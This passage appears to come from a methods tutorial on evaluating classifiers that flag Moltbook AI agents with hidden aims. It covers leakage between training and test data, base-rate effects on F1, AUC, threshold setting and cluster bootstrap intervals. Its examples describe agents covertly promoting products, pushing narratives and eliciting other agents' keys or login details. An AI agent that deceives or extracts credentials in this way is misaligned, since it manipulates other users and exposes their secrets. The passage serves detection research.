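The simplest check is to count the test comments whose author also appears in training. A more informative check is a baseline that ignores the comment and predicts the label its author had most often in training. If this baseline does well on the held-out community, the leak is serious. The remedy is to split by agent as well as by community, and to limit how many comments any one agent contributes. *You Are What You Tweet* (2020) summarises work by Arango and colleagues on hate speech on Twitter, where the same few prolific accounts had appeared in both training and test data. They split the data by account and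 kept at most 250 tweets per account and class. *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features* (2026) cites an estimate that failing to separate authors inflates results by 5 to 10 percentage points, though the estimate is for authorship tasks rather than intent.

Agents that write in several communities also make those communities harder to tell apart. When Goyal and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of five communities a text came from, it was right 60.3% of the time on Moltbook. After they removed every agent that wrote in more than one community, accuracy rose to 80.2%, while on Reddit it barely changed (74.1% and 73.5%). They conclude that Moltbook's communities seem alike mainly because they share authors. That is probably part of the explanation, but they don't mention keeping each agent's texts in one fold of the cross-validation.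 If every remaining agent writes in only one community, a classifier can identify the community by recognising the agent. Some of the 20-point rise could therefore come from the leak described here, and rerunning the test with agents separated would show how much.

**Near-duplicate text.** Zerhoudi and colleagues report a duplicate rate of 32.9%, counting posts with an identical title and body. They also say that they removed exact duplicates, so it is unclear which stage of the data the rate describes. Feng and colleagues found that posts in a fixed format for trading a token called mbc-20 made up 57.2% of all posts in their month of data and had reached 47 of 160 communities with no connection to such trading. These figures are for posts, and comments may differ.

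Exact copies are easy to find by comparing texts after lowercasing them and removing punctuation and extra spaces. For near-copies, Zerhoudi and colleagues used SimHash, which turns each text into a 64-bit string so that similar texts get similar strings, and matched strings that differed in at most three bits. Changing one word in a short comment can alter more than three bits, so comparing the short word sequences that two comments share is safer. Replacing product names and links with placeholders first also helps, because an advertiser can reuse the same pitch for a wallet and a booking site. All copies should then stay on the same side of the split. Deleting all but one copy would also work, but builders should record how many there were, since repetition may be the best evidence of spam.

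Comments under one post share a title and often answer or quote each other. A thread belongs to one community, so it can appear in both the training and test data only if someone publishes the same post in several communities. That isn't rare on Moltbook, where 30.4% of posts in the data of Feng and colleagues have a title that occurs at least three times, though not all of these are the same post. Builders can look for copies by checking for shared post identifiers and matching titles, then keep each thread and its copies on one side of the split.

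Splitting threads distorts the ID test more than the test on unseen communities. If a thread is split between the training data and the ID test, the ID score rises but the score on unseen communities doesn't, so the gap between them looks larger than it should. Leaks from the training data into the test on unseen communities have the opposite effect, because they raise that score and hide a real loss in performance. Both tests therefore need the same rules about agents, duplicates and threads.

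An operator can run 50 agents from one persona template, a system prompt in which only the community and product names change. Because the agents have different account names, a split by agent can put some of them in the training set and others in the test set. Researchers who wrote the personas can check for shared templates by masking community and product names in the prompts and comparing the remaining text. They can then hold out each family of similar prompts as a unit, as Echeverría and colleagues did with botnets.

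On a real platform, the prompts are private and the substitutes are poor. Each account is linked to an owner, but one operator may use several owner accounts. Agents also have public profiles, but Feng and colleagues found a description of at least 50 characters for only 22.2% of them. Even among these agents, only 11% of comments were similar enough to the agent's description to pass a threshold that 5% of randomly paired comments would also pass. Builders can still group accounts that share an owner, a profile text or a stock phrase, but they shouldn't claim to have separated every template.

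A language model told to advertise discreetly may do it in much the same way in every community, so a classifier may recognise phrasing from training even when the community is new. In Molt-Intent each persona belongs to one community, so no agent appears in both the training and test data, but the same three models wrote the comments in both. If one model wrote most of the malicious training comments, the classifier can guess the label just by recognising the model. A table of labels by model will show whether this is the case, and training a classifier to identify the model will show how recognisable the models are. Researchers generating their own data can have every model write benign and malicious comments in equal proportions, then leave out one model at a time. They usually can't do this with Moltbook data because, as Goyal and colleagues note of their own collection, nothing records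 which model an agent runs on.

### An example with eight communities

Suppose a builder has 16 comments (a real dataset would need thousands) from eight communities and holds out m/travel and m/cooking. That leaves 12 comments for training, before the builder checks for shared agents and duplicates.

| No. | Community | Agent | Comment | Intent type | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | m/crypto | Aster | Recommends a wallet app | Subtle promotion | Dropped: Aster is in m/travel |
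| 2 | m/crypto | Birch | Explains paper backups | Organic | Training |
| 3 | m/trading | Birch | Compares fees | Organic | Training |
| 4 | m/trading | Cedar | "Great point, saving this for my owner" | Organic | Dropped: copy of 16 |
| 5 | m/coding | Dahlia | Recommends a closed-source editor | Subtle promotion | Training |
| 6 | m/coding | Elm | Asks others to paste their settings | Elicitation | Dropped: Elm is in m/cooking |
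| 7 | m/security | Elm | Asks where others store their keys | Elicitation | Dropped: Elm is in m/cooking |
| 8 | m/security | Fern | Explains how to replace a leaked key | Organic | Training |
| 9 | m/philosophy | Cedar | Disputes an argument about memory | Organic | Training |
| 10 | m/philosophy | Gorse | "Great point! Saving this for my owner" | Organic | Dropped: near-copy of 16 |
| 11 | m/music | Hazel | Explains a chord change | Organic | Training |
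| 12 | m/music | Aster | Recommends a sheet-music app | Subtle promotion | Dropped: Aster is in m/travel |
| 13 | m/travel | Aster | Recommends a booking site | Subtle promotion | Test |
| 14 | m/travel | Iris | Gives packing advice | Organic | Test |
| 15 | m/cooking | Elm | Asks how others log in to order groceries | Elicitation | Test |
| 16 | m/cooking | Juniper | "Great point, saving this for my owner" | Organic | Test |

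Holding out the agents removes four of the 12 training comments, and holding out the duplicates removes another two, leaving six. If the builder takes the stock phrase as a sign that Cedar, Gorse and Juniper run on the same template, they also have to remove comment 9.

Malicious comments were dropped at a higher rate than the others. Five of the original 12 comments were malicious, but only one of the remaining six is. Both elicitation comments are gone, so the classifier's first example of elicitation will be in m/cooking. If it misclassifies comment 15, the builder can't tell whether the new community or the new intent type caused the error. Counting the remaining comments of each type after every round of dropping helps catch this problem.

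The builder could instead keep all 12 comments for training and drop the overlapping comments from the test set, but that would remove comments 13, 15 and 16, leaving a single piece of packing advice to test on. Even in a large dataset, the test set would contain only agents that stick to one community, and they may behave differently from the rest. Dropping comments from the training set is usually better, provided that the builder also trains a second classifier on a random sample of the original training data that is the same size as the reduced set and has a similar mix of intent types. Without that comparison, the builder can't separate the effect of removing the leak from the effect of having less training data.

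With leave-one-community-out testing, the number of comments removed from training differs from run to run. When m/travel alone is the test community, only comments 1 and 12 have to be removed, so the classifier can train on 12 of the other 14. Elm's comments stay in because Elm never posts in m/travel. Leaving out one community at a time therefore usually keeps more training data than holding out several together.

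An alternative to dropping comments is to put all those linked by an agent, a duplicate or a thread on the same side of the split. This works if the linked groups are small. On Moltbook, so many agents comment in more than one community that the links may join most of the data into a single group, which could not be divided between training and test.

Whether the test should use new agents depends on what the builder wants to measure. A moderator opening a new community on Moltbook will see some agents whose comments elsewhere were in the training data, and recognising them is useful. To measure how well the classifier handles unseen agents, the builder has to keep all of the test agents' comments out of training. The most informative plan is to report four results, one for each combination of familiar or unseen community and familiar or unseen agent. The example is too small for this, because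 each of the six familiar communities has only one comment left in training, and removing it to test an unseen agent would make the community unseen too.

### What else changes with the community

Most datasets that differ in community also differ in other ways. Qiao and colleagues list differences in topic, collection period, platform, bot behaviour and collection method among the reasons bot detectors fail on new datasets. For intent in comments, seven shifts are worth separating.

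| Shift | Example | How to test it with little else changing |
|---|---|---|
| Community | From m/crypto to m/trading, with the same subjects and agents | Hold out a community whose subjects appear in training |
| Topic | A thread about travel insurance in m/crypto | Hold out a subject within familiar communities |
| Agent | A new covert advertiser in m/crypto | Hold out agents within familiar communities |
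| Underlying model | The same persona on a model absent from training | Hold out one model |
| Intent type | Elicitation, when training contained only promotion | Hold out one malicious type |
| Platform | From Moltbook to Reddit | Match communities on both platforms by name and subject |
| Time | m/crypto three months later | Train on older comments and test on newer ones |

Community and topic are the easiest to confuse. On Moltbook, the classifier built by Goyal and colleagues scored lowest at identifying m/philosophy (F1 of 0.460) and m/consciousness (0.510). Training on one and holding out the other would change the community but not much of the vocabulary. In contrast, m/general covers so many subjects that a classifier trained on that community can still encounter new topics there. Separating a classifier's response to topic from its response to intent requires a different test that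 combines each topic with each intent.

The effect of time is easier to isolate. Matyjaszek trained models on comments up to December 2024 and tested them on comments from the following eleven months. The best model's F1 fell from 0.998 to 0.981, and its recall fell from 0.998 to 0.967. The loss is small, but most of these bots openly identify themselves as bots, and an agent with a hidden aim has more reason than they do to change its methods.

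Goyal and colleagues also ran a held-out-community test on Moltbook data, but their classifier predicted whether a text came from Moltbook or Reddit, not its intent. The best version, which combined word frequencies with stylistic features, was 95.2% accurate on a random split. They then left each of the five communities out of training in turn, on both platforms.

| Held-out community | Accuracy |
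|---|---|
| Technology | 0.953 |
| Philosophy | 0.938 |
| Off My Chest | 0.911 |
| Consciousness | 0.908 |
| Trading | 0.892 |

The largest loss is about six points, which would be an excellent result for an intent classifier. But the researchers warn that their classifier distinguishes Moltbook from Reddit in these communities and is not a general detector of machine-written text. They did not test it on text from an unfamiliar model posted on a human platform. They also don't describe separating the agents used for training from those used for testing. A third of the agents wrote in several communities, so some of the "unseen" Moltbook texts probably came from agents whose other texts were in the training data.

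The task is also much easier than detecting intent. Moltbook's agents differ from Reddit's users in ways that hold in all five communities, including longer words, less slang and fewer function words (such as "the" and "of"). A classifier using only features of style was about 92% accurate on a random split, and hiding giveaway words such as "moltbook" and "agent" lowered the accuracy of a classifier based on word frequencies by only half a point. A covert advertiser and a sincere agent on Moltbook may run on the same model and write in the same style, so an intent classifier has far fewer cues that are certain to carry over to a new community.

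## Measuring the drop between seen and unseen communities

Suppose a classifier has an F1 of 0.71 on new comments from the communities it trained on and 0.59 on comments from six communities absent from its training data, after its builders have dealt with shared agents and duplicates. The breakdown by community in these invented results makes it less clear that the move to new communities caused the whole 0.12 drop.

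| Test comments from | Malicious flagged | Benign flagged | Recall | FPR | F1 | AUC | Reference AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen communities | 180 of 300 | 30 of 600 | 60% | 5% | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| m/travel | 60 of 100 | 10 of 200 | 60% | 5% | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| m/cooking | 12 of 20 | 14 of 280 | 60% | 5% | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| m/gaming | 85 of 100 | 40 of 200 | 85% | 20% | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
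| m/gardening | 33 of 100 | 2 of 200 | 33% | 1% | 0.49 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| m/politics | 33 of 100 | 10 of 200 | 33% | 5% | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| m/history | 37 of 100 | 20 of 200 | 37% | 10% | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| All six unseen | 260 of 520 | 96 of 1,280 | 50% | 7.5% | 0.59 | | |

AUC measures how well a classifier's scores rank malicious comments above benign ones. The last column gives the AUC of a reference classifier, a prompted language model that was not trained on labelled comments.

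The classifier's F1 is highest in m/gaming, where it wrongly flags one in five benign comments. In m/cooking, its error rate is the same as in the seen communities, but its F1 is nearly 0.2 lower.

### F1 and the share of malicious comments

The m/cooking result has a simple explanation, because F1 depends on the base rate. A third of the test comments from the seen communities are malicious, but only one in 15 from m/cooking is. Write *r* for recall, *f* for the false-positive rate and *p* for the base rate. Out of all comments, the classifier correctly flags a share *rp* and wrongly flags a share *f*(1 − *p*), so

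precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

F1 = 2*rp* / (*p* + *rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

For a classifier with a recall of 60% and an FPR of 10%, these formulas give the following.

| Base rate | Flagged per 1,000 comments | Of these, malicious | Precision | F1 | F1 from flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 325 | 270 | 83% | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| 5% | 125 | 30 | 24% | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| 1% | 105 | 6 | 6% | 0.10 | 0.02 |

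The last column gives the F1 of a program that flags every comment without reading it, a baseline that should accompany every reported F1. Such a program has a recall and an FPR of 100%, and its F1 is 2*p* / (1 + *p*), where *p* is the share of comments that are malicious. In Molt-Intent's test on unseen communities, 498 of the 1,098 comments (about 45%) are malicious, so the baseline F1 is 0.62.

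This baseline also matters when builders choose a threshold. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, prove that if a classifier gives every comment the same score, flagging everything maximises its expected F1. A builder who tunes the threshold for F1 in a community where the classifier has learned nothing useful will therefore flag every comment. They also show that when the scores are true probabilities, the best threshold for F1 is half the best achievable F1. A classifier that can reach an F1 of 0.70 should flag comments that score 0.35 or higher, and one that can reach only 0.34 should flag those that score 0.17 or higher. So a threshold tuned for F1 on one mix of comments will usually be wrong for another.

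Nobody knows the base rate of hidden aims on Moltbook. *Form Without Function* reports spam flags on 1.1% of 6.7 million comments and 10.0% of 1.3 million posts. Spam is only one malicious aim and the easiest to notice, so the base rate could be higher, but 45% is probably far above what a moderator will see. At a base rate of 1%, the classifier in the table flags 99 benign comments for every 6 malicious ones.

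*On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) points out that the base rate can change which of two classifiers scores better. A more cautious classifier, with a recall of 40% and an FPR of 2%, would have an F1 of 0.56 at a base rate of 45%, well below the 0.70 in the table. At a base rate of 5%, its F1 would be 0.45, well above the table's 0.34. A benchmark with many malicious comments favours classifiers that flag more comments, so builders who use it to choose a classifier may choose the wrong one for a real platform.

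Averaging over classes doesn't solve the problem. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) and *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) both show that macro-F1 still depends on how common each class is. Choosing the threshold with the best macro-F1 can also make a classifier assign a rare class frequently when it lacks the features to predict that class. Lipton and colleagues found this in software that assigns 26,853 subject labels to medical articles, and it could also happen with a rare intent type.

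Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and 1 − FPR, does not depend on the base rate, and a detector that flags everything scores only 50%. But it gives equal weight to the share of advertisers missed and the share of benign agents wrongly flagged. Balanced accuracy is higher in m/gaming (82.5%) than in m/travel (77.5%), though most moderators would much prefer the result in m/travel. If malicious comments made up 1% of each community, precision would be 4% in m/gaming and 11% in m/travel.

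It is therefore best to report recall and FPR separately for every community, along with precision at two or three stated base rates, such as 1%, 5% and 45%. *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (2020) describes a similar practice in image recognition, where researchers compute a "normalized precision" using one standard ratio of positive to negative cases. If m/cooking had the same base rate as the seen communities, its F1 would be 0.71, so its apparent drop comes entirely from its mix of comments.

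### Three causes of a real drop

The remaining differences in the table could have any of three causes. The comments in a new community may be harder for anyone to judge, the classifier may be worse at ranking them, or it may rank them as well as before but use a threshold that no longer fits. Builders need to know which cause applies because each requires a different response.

The AUC (area under the ROC curve) measures how well the scores rank malicious comments above benign ones. The ROC curve plots recall against FPR as the threshold moves from highest to lowest. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen malicious comment scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, counting ties as half. Suppose two malicious comments score 0.9 and 0.4, and three benign ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Of the six malicious-benign pairs, only the pair of 0.4 and 0.6 is in the wrong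 order, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

AUC compares malicious comments with benign ones in pairs, so the number of each doesn't matter, except that small numbers make it noisier. *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) recommends it for this reason when the base rate varies. But AUC covers all thresholds, including those with an FPR of 50% that nobody would use, so two classifiers with equal AUCs can differ a lot at an FPR of 5%. It also depends on the mix of intent types, because a community with plenty of blatant spam is easier to classify than one full of narrative pushing. Builders can check the effect of this mix by computing an AUC for each intent type against the benign comments.

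Builders should also compute the AUC within each community rather than only on the pooled comments. The classifier gives nearly all comments higher scores in m/gaming than in m/gardening, so a benign comment about games can outscore a covert advertisement for seeds. If the scores in each community follow normal curves, the pooled AUC is about 0.86, even though the AUC within each community is 0.91. A builder who looked only at the pooled figure would conclude that the ranking had worsened, when only the overall level of the scores differs.

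**Harder comments.** In m/politics the trained classifier's AUC falls from 0.91 to 0.80. The reference classifier's AUC also falls by 0.11. It has had no labelled examples from either set of communities, so none of these communities is more familiar to it through training on this task. The likeliest explanation is that comments in m/politics contain less evidence of their purpose, and there is a limit to what any classifier can do about that. If a share *u* of the malicious comments are indistinguishable from benign ones, the classifier can only guess on pairs that include them, and

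AUC ≤ 1 − *u*/2.

With *u* at 40%, no classifier that reads only the comments could get above 0.80. More training data would not help.

A language model is an imperfect reference because its pretraining data may have included far more about politics than about gardening. It may also make the same mistakes as the trained classifier, particularly if both come from the same model family. A few hundred comments labelled by people who can't see the assigned labels make a useful second reference.

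**Worse ranking.** In m/history the trained classifier's AUC falls to 0.75, while the reference stays at 0.80. So the comments are no harder to judge than before, but what the classifier learned from its training communities works badly here. For example, it may have learned to look for product names, while the malicious agents in m/history push a political narrative. People usually mean this failure when they say a classifier doesn't generalise. Fixing it requires different training data or a different classifier, because changing the threshold doesn't change the ranking.

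The old threshold is too low for m/gaming and too high for m/gardening. In m/gaming the AUC is unchanged, but the FPR at that threshold has jumped from 5% to 20%, perhaps because ordinary members often recommend games and gadgets, which raises every score. Recall has also risen, which is why F1 looks so good. In m/gardening the scores have fallen, giving an FPR of 1% and a recall of only 33%, and lowering the threshold would recover most of the lost recall. Recall in m/politics is also 33%, but lowering the threshold there would mostly add false flags.

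To detect a misplaced threshold, the builder has to set the threshold on the seen communities and then measure the false positive rate in each new one without adjusting anything. Reporting the best F1 over all thresholds hides the problem, since a real moderator has to choose a threshold before knowing the correct labels.

These causes can occur together, as in m/history, where the ranking is poor and the threshold is also too low, giving an FPR of 10%. Raising the threshold until the FPR is back at 5% would cut recall from 37% to about 25% (again assuming normal curves). The lower figure is a fairer measure of how much the poor ranking hurts detection.

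### Calibration and resetting the threshold

A classifier's scores are calibrated if they can be read as probabilities, so that 70% of the comments with a score of 0.7 are malicious. Neural networks are often overconfident, and a common correction is to divide the logarithms of their probabilities by a number called the temperature, then convert the results back into probabilities that add up to one. Al-Lawati and colleagues do this to the probabilities that a language model gives to the five intent types. They chose the temperature that made the true intents in their training data most probable, which was 7.86. With only two labels, this temperature would reduce a probability of 99% to 64%. They also mix in 10% of a uniform distribution so that no intent type gets a probability of zero, and they use the same settings in the unseen communities.

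Calibration in one place doesn't guarantee calibration in another. Even if nothing changes except the base rate, from *p* to *p*′, the odds that a comment with a given score is malicious change by a fixed factor:

new odds = old odds × [*p*′ / (1 − *p*′)] / [*p* / (1 − *p*)].

If a classifier is calibrated at a base rate of 45% malicious comments, a comment it scores at 0.70 has only a 13% probability of being malicious when the base rate is 5%. A moderator who treats comments with that score as probably malicious will be wrong about most of them.

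A change in the base rate alone does not affect the false positive rate (FPR) at a fixed threshold. But builders often choose the threshold that minimises total errors, which depends on the base rate. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) gives an example with two overlapping normal curves. When positive cases are twice as common as negative ones, the error-minimising threshold falls to 0.65 and the FPR is 25.7%. A threshold chosen to hold the FPR at 5% stays at 1.65 regardless of the mix. This is a good reason to set the threshold from benign comments alone for a classifier trained on data in which over a third of the comments are malicious.

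The same approach works for a new community. The builder collects some benign comments from it, runs the classifier on them and sets the threshold high in the resulting list of scores, at a position that depends on the number of comments. If the threshold flags 5% of the sample, the true FPR will often be higher than 5% by chance. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, set thresholds this way on 1,000 simulated datasets, and only about half of the resulting classifiers had a true FPR below 5%.

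Their alternative starts from the safest choice, which is to put the threshold at the highest benign score in the sample. The true FPR can exceed a limit α only if all *n* benign comments happened to score below the top α of the community's benign comments, and the probability of that is (1 − α)ⁿ. For this probability to be at most δ, the builder needs

*n* ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

With this method, the builder needs at least 59 benign comments to be 95% sure that the FPR is at most 5%. The minimum rises to 149 for a limit of 2% and 299 for a limit of 1%.

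Labelling more benign comments than the minimum lets the builder set a lower threshold. With 200 benign comments and a limit of 5%, the builder can choose a threshold that flags four of them and still have the 95% guarantee. In m/gaming, assuming normal curves, recall at a typical threshold would rise from about 41% with 59 benign comments to 47% with 200. It would be 60% if the builder knew exactly where the 5% point was.

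Benign comments are easy to find when nearly all comments are benign. Labellers will sometimes mistake a well-disguised malicious comment for a benign one, but this is fairly harmless here. If that comment has a high score, it raises the threshold, which lowers recall but does not raise the FPR. Recall is harder to measure because it requires malicious comments, which are rare.

A classifier may also be allowed to give no verdict, which would suit comments like the wallet reply. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) presents a method for limiting both kinds of error among the comments that get a verdict. The method needs a minimum number of labelled comments from each class, including the malicious one. If either class has too few, it gives no verdict on any comment, even if the scores separate the classes perfectly.

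Tong and colleagues assume that the benign examples are independent. Fifty-nine comments from three agents are not independent, and neither are 59 comments from one thread. The builder should take one comment from each of 59 agents, spread over many threads.

### Why the number of comments overstates the evidence

Independence matters just as much for the margin of error. The six unseen communities contribute 1,280 benign test comments. The average FPR over the six communities is 7.7%, with a 95% interval from 6.2% to 9.1% if each comment is treated as independent evidence. This interval estimates only how much the average would vary with other comments from these same six communities. It doesn't cover other unseen communities, which the test was meant to find out about.

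Comments by one agent also resemble each other. If an agent in m/gaming ends every comment with a recommendation and the classifier wrongly flags 25 of them, those errors are one mistake repeated 25 times. For groups of *m* comments with a correlation of ρ, a standard formula estimates the effective sample size by dividing the number of comments by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. If the correlation between the errors on one persona's three comments in Molt-Intent were 0.5 (nobody has published the figure), the 2,043 test comments would carry as much information as about 1,020 independent ones. Al-Lawati and colleagues resample individual items when comparing methods, so their margins of error are probably too narrow.

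A cluster bootstrap takes communities as the unit instead. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide for economists, describes the general method, and for a classifier the steps are these:

1. Calculate the result of interest, such as the FPR, for each of the *G* test communities.
2. Draw *G* communities at random with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
3. Recalculate the overall result from the drawn communities, keeping all of a community's comments together and counting them twice if it was drawn twice.
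4. Repeat this about 10,000 times.
5. Take the values that cut off the lowest and highest 2.5% of the results as the ends of a 95% interval.

To get an interval for the drop, the builder draws seen and unseen communities separately in each bootstrap round and subtracts the unseen result from the seen one. When comparing two classifiers, the builder must use the same draws for both. Drawing whole communities also keeps each agent's comments together, unless the agent writes in several test communities, as many do on Moltbook. The communities are then not fully independent, so the builder should repeat the bootstrap with agents as the unit and report the wider interval. Neither version accounts for random variation between training runs, so the builder should first average each community's result over several runs.

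### An example from 25 subreddits

The choice of unit can make a large difference, as a study of toxicity on Reddit shows. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 931,640 posts from 21 polarised communities that support, oppose or debate AI and from four general ones, such as r/ChatGPT. After cleaning the data, they used a language model to label each post as toxic or not. It labelled 30.0% of posts in the polarised communities as toxic, compared with 4.4% in the general ones.

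The odds of a post being toxic are 9.23 times as high in polarised communities as in the other group. From the paper's counts, an ordinary interval for this odds ratio, which treats all 335,645 labelled posts as independent, would run from about 9.0 to 9.5. The paper's bootstrap over subreddits gives 6.4 to 12.5, roughly 13 times as wide. Polarised communities are still clearly more toxic, but the size of the difference is much less certain than the ordinary interval suggests.

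Zhang and colleagues also recalculated the odds ratio 25 times, leaving out a different community each time, and it stayed between 8.4 and 9.7. This range shows only that no single community is responsible for the result, and it is not a confidence interval. The check is useful alongside the bootstrap because it takes minutes to compute and is easy to understand.

The study also shows how pooling can mislead. One subreddit, r/DefendingAIArt, supplies 94.3% of the pro-AI posts. With all posts pooled, pro-AI communities are the most toxic, at 35.6% against 29.1% for anti-AI ones. When every subreddit counts equally, pro-AI communities are less toxic than anti-AI ones, at 25.3% against 27.5%, and there is no significant difference among pro-AI, anti-AI and mixed communities in a test that treats each subreddit as one observation. A large community can dominate a classifier's pooled FPR in the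 same way.

Zhang and colleagues correct for the language model's labelling errors as well. A classifier flags a share *q* = *rp* + *f*(1 − *p*) of all comments, and solving for the base rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction,

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

The correction raises their odds ratio to 11.10. It can also estimate the base rate in a new community without any labelling, but only if recall and FPR are the same there as where the builder measured them. In m/travel the classifier flags 23% of the comments, and the formula, using the recall and FPR from the seen communities, correctly gives a base rate of 33%. In m/gaming it flags 42%, and the formula gives 67%, twice the true figure, because the threshold no longer fits the community.

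### Six communities are very few

Six communities allow only 46,656 possible ordered draws, so a computer can list them all instead of sampling. For the average FPR of 7.7% in the invented table, the bootstrap interval is 3.7% to 13.3%. This is over three times as wide as the interval based on comments, but still too narrow.

One reason is that the six communities in the sample probably don't cover the full range on the platform, and resampling them can't add the communities that are missing. Each community, including m/gaming with its FPR of 20%, is also absent from about a third of the draws. The bootstrap also ignores the extra uncertainty from estimating the spread between communities from only six. A *t* interval accounts for that uncertainty and runs from 0.7% to 14.7%, but it assumes that FPRs are normally distributed across communities. Six values are too few to confirm this, and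 the 20% for m/gaming makes it doubtful.

Economists have studied this problem at length because their data often come from a few states or regions. *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (2023) simulated 24 groups, two of which received a treatment that had no effect. One form of the wild cluster bootstrap, a relative of the method above, detected an effect almost 28% of the time instead of the intended 5%. A comparison between 22 seen communities and two unseen ones would have the same weakness. The wild cluster bootstrap is popular for small numbers of groups. According to *Randomization Inference* (2024), however, it seems to be valid there only if the groups are rather similar, and communities chosen to test generalisation are supposed to differ.

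Molt-Intent has seven seen and six unseen communities, too few to estimate the average drop precisely by any method. Builders should therefore report the results in a table with one row per community, giving the number of agents and comments, recall, FPR, AUC and the reference classifier's AUC. Recalculating the average with one community left out at a time then shows how much it depends on any of them. Without m/gaming, the average FPR in the unseen communities drops from 7.7% to 5.2%, almost the same as in the seen communities, so that one community accounts for most of the apparent problem with false flags.

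The summary should report the worst community's results, even if they are already in the table. A low average elsewhere doesn't help members of m/gaming, and a moderator deciding whether to switch the classifier on in a new community needs to know how badly it could perform. The worst FPR and the worst recall should appear separately, since they often come from different communities (here m/gaming for FPR, and m/gardening and m/politics for recall). Small communities can produce extreme values by chance, so the worst value needs its own interval. For m/gaming, 40 false flags among 200 comments give a range of roughly 15% to 26% if each comment comes from a different agent, which is too far above 5% to be explained by chance.

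Even the largest drop among the six test communities is not a safe upper limit, because a new community drawn from the same population has a one in seven chance of a larger drop. The builder would need 19 test communities to bring that chance down to one in 20.

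## How classifiers that read only the comment perform

On Molt-Intent, a small trained classifier and a larger prompted one both miss more than half of the malicious comments. The trained classifier is BERT, a language model that Al-Lawati and colleagues fine-tuned on labelled comments. It finds about 45% of the malicious comments in the communities it trained on and about 36% in new ones. Qwen3-8B, which received a prompt but no training on the task, finds about 41% in the communities BERT trained on and about 49% in the new ones. In the new communities, both classifiers wrongly flag about one benign comment in eight.

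### What changes between the two tests

The training data come from the seven communities whose real posts the researchers surveyed to define the intent types. The unseen communities are m/art, m/philosophy, m/politics, m/travel, m/consciousness and m/shitposts.

| | Training | ID test | OOD test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communities | 7 | The same 7 | 6 others |
| Personas | 189 | 315 | 366 |
| Comments | 189 | 945 | 1,098 |
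| Malicious comments | 69 (37%) | 411 (43%) | 498 (45%) |

(The persona counts for the two tests assume that each persona wrote one comment per agent model.)

Five of the seven seen communities deal with software or money, and none of the six unseen ones does. Community and topic therefore change together, so the test can't separate their effects. Performance might drop much less with a smaller change in topic, such as training on m/crypto and testing on a new community about trading.

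The tests on seen and unseen communities are alike in most other ways. They use the same intent types, and the same models wrote the personas, checked them and wrote the comments. The comments all reply to Moltbook posts from before 24 February 2026. Both tests also use personas that are absent from training, so the agents are equally new in each. This makes the comparison cleaner than most in bot detection.

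The ID score may still be somewhat inflated. GPT-5 wrote the personas in batches of 20, and the researchers split one pool of them between training and the ID test. They describe no step for keeping similar personas on the same side of the split, so two nearly identical wallet promoters, one in training and one in the ID test, could raise the ID score without affecting the OOD score.

The mix of malicious aims also differs slightly between the ID and OOD tests. The first version of the dataset includes counts by type for the seen communities, and its 178 benign test personas, times three models, match the current total of 534 benign comments. Assuming that only spam was added later, promotion and elicitation make up 53% of the malicious comments in the ID test and 46% in the OOD test. If BERT's recall were 30 points higher on those two types than on narrative pushing and spam, the change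 in the mix would account for about two points of its nine-point drop.

### How the methods work

Each method below assigns a comment one of the five intent types. Organic contribution counts as "benign", and the other four types count as "malicious".

Zero-shot prompting means asking a language model for an answer without showing it any labelled examples. Qwen3-8B is prompted to output only the most likely intent from the list. It decodes greedily, always taking the most probable next token, so the same comment normally gets the same answer each time.

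In self-consistency, the model answers the same question 11 times, with some randomness in the sampling, and the most common answer is used. Because the vote is over intent types, a comment can pass as benign even when most of the answers are malicious. This happens if five answers are "organic", three are "promotion" and three are "narrative pushing". A builder could instead add up the malicious votes. That would also give each comment a score from 0 to 11 and the builder a threshold to adjust, which a single zero-shot answer doesn't provide.

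Chain-of-thought prompting instructs the model to think step by step about the poster's likely intent before naming it. Self-refine makes three calls to the model. The first produces a label, the second searches the comment for evidence against that label, and the third keeps or changes the label based on the result.

Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters. BERT turns the whole input into a list of numbers. One small added layer uses these numbers to predict whether the comment is benign or malicious, and another uses them to predict the intent type. The researchers trained BERT and both layers together for ten passes through the data, giving errors on rare classes more weight. They held back 20% of the training data to choose the best version of the model, leaving about 151 comments to learn from. With 16 comments in each batch, the model was updated about 100 times over the ten passes.

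### Results on comments

Al-Lawati and colleagues report F1 and the false-positive rate. Recall follows from these and the base rate by rearranging the formula for F1:

*r* = F1 × (*p* + *f*(1 − *p*)) / (*p*(2 − F1)).

For BERT in the seen communities, F1 is 0.558, *p* is 0.435 and *f* is about 0.125, which gives a recall of 0.45. This agrees with the pooled recall in the paper. The last two columns of the table and both rows for flagging every comment are calculated.

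| Classifier | Communities | F1 | FPR | Recall | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Seen | 0.558 | 12–13% | 45% | 66% |
| BERT | Unseen | 0.472 | 12–13% | 36% | 62% |
| Zero-shot | Seen | 0.544 | 8% | 41% | 67% |
| Zero-shot | Unseen | 0.595 | 13% | 49% | 68% |
| Flag everything | Seen | 0.61 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Flag everything | Unseen | 0.62 | 100% | 100% | 50% |

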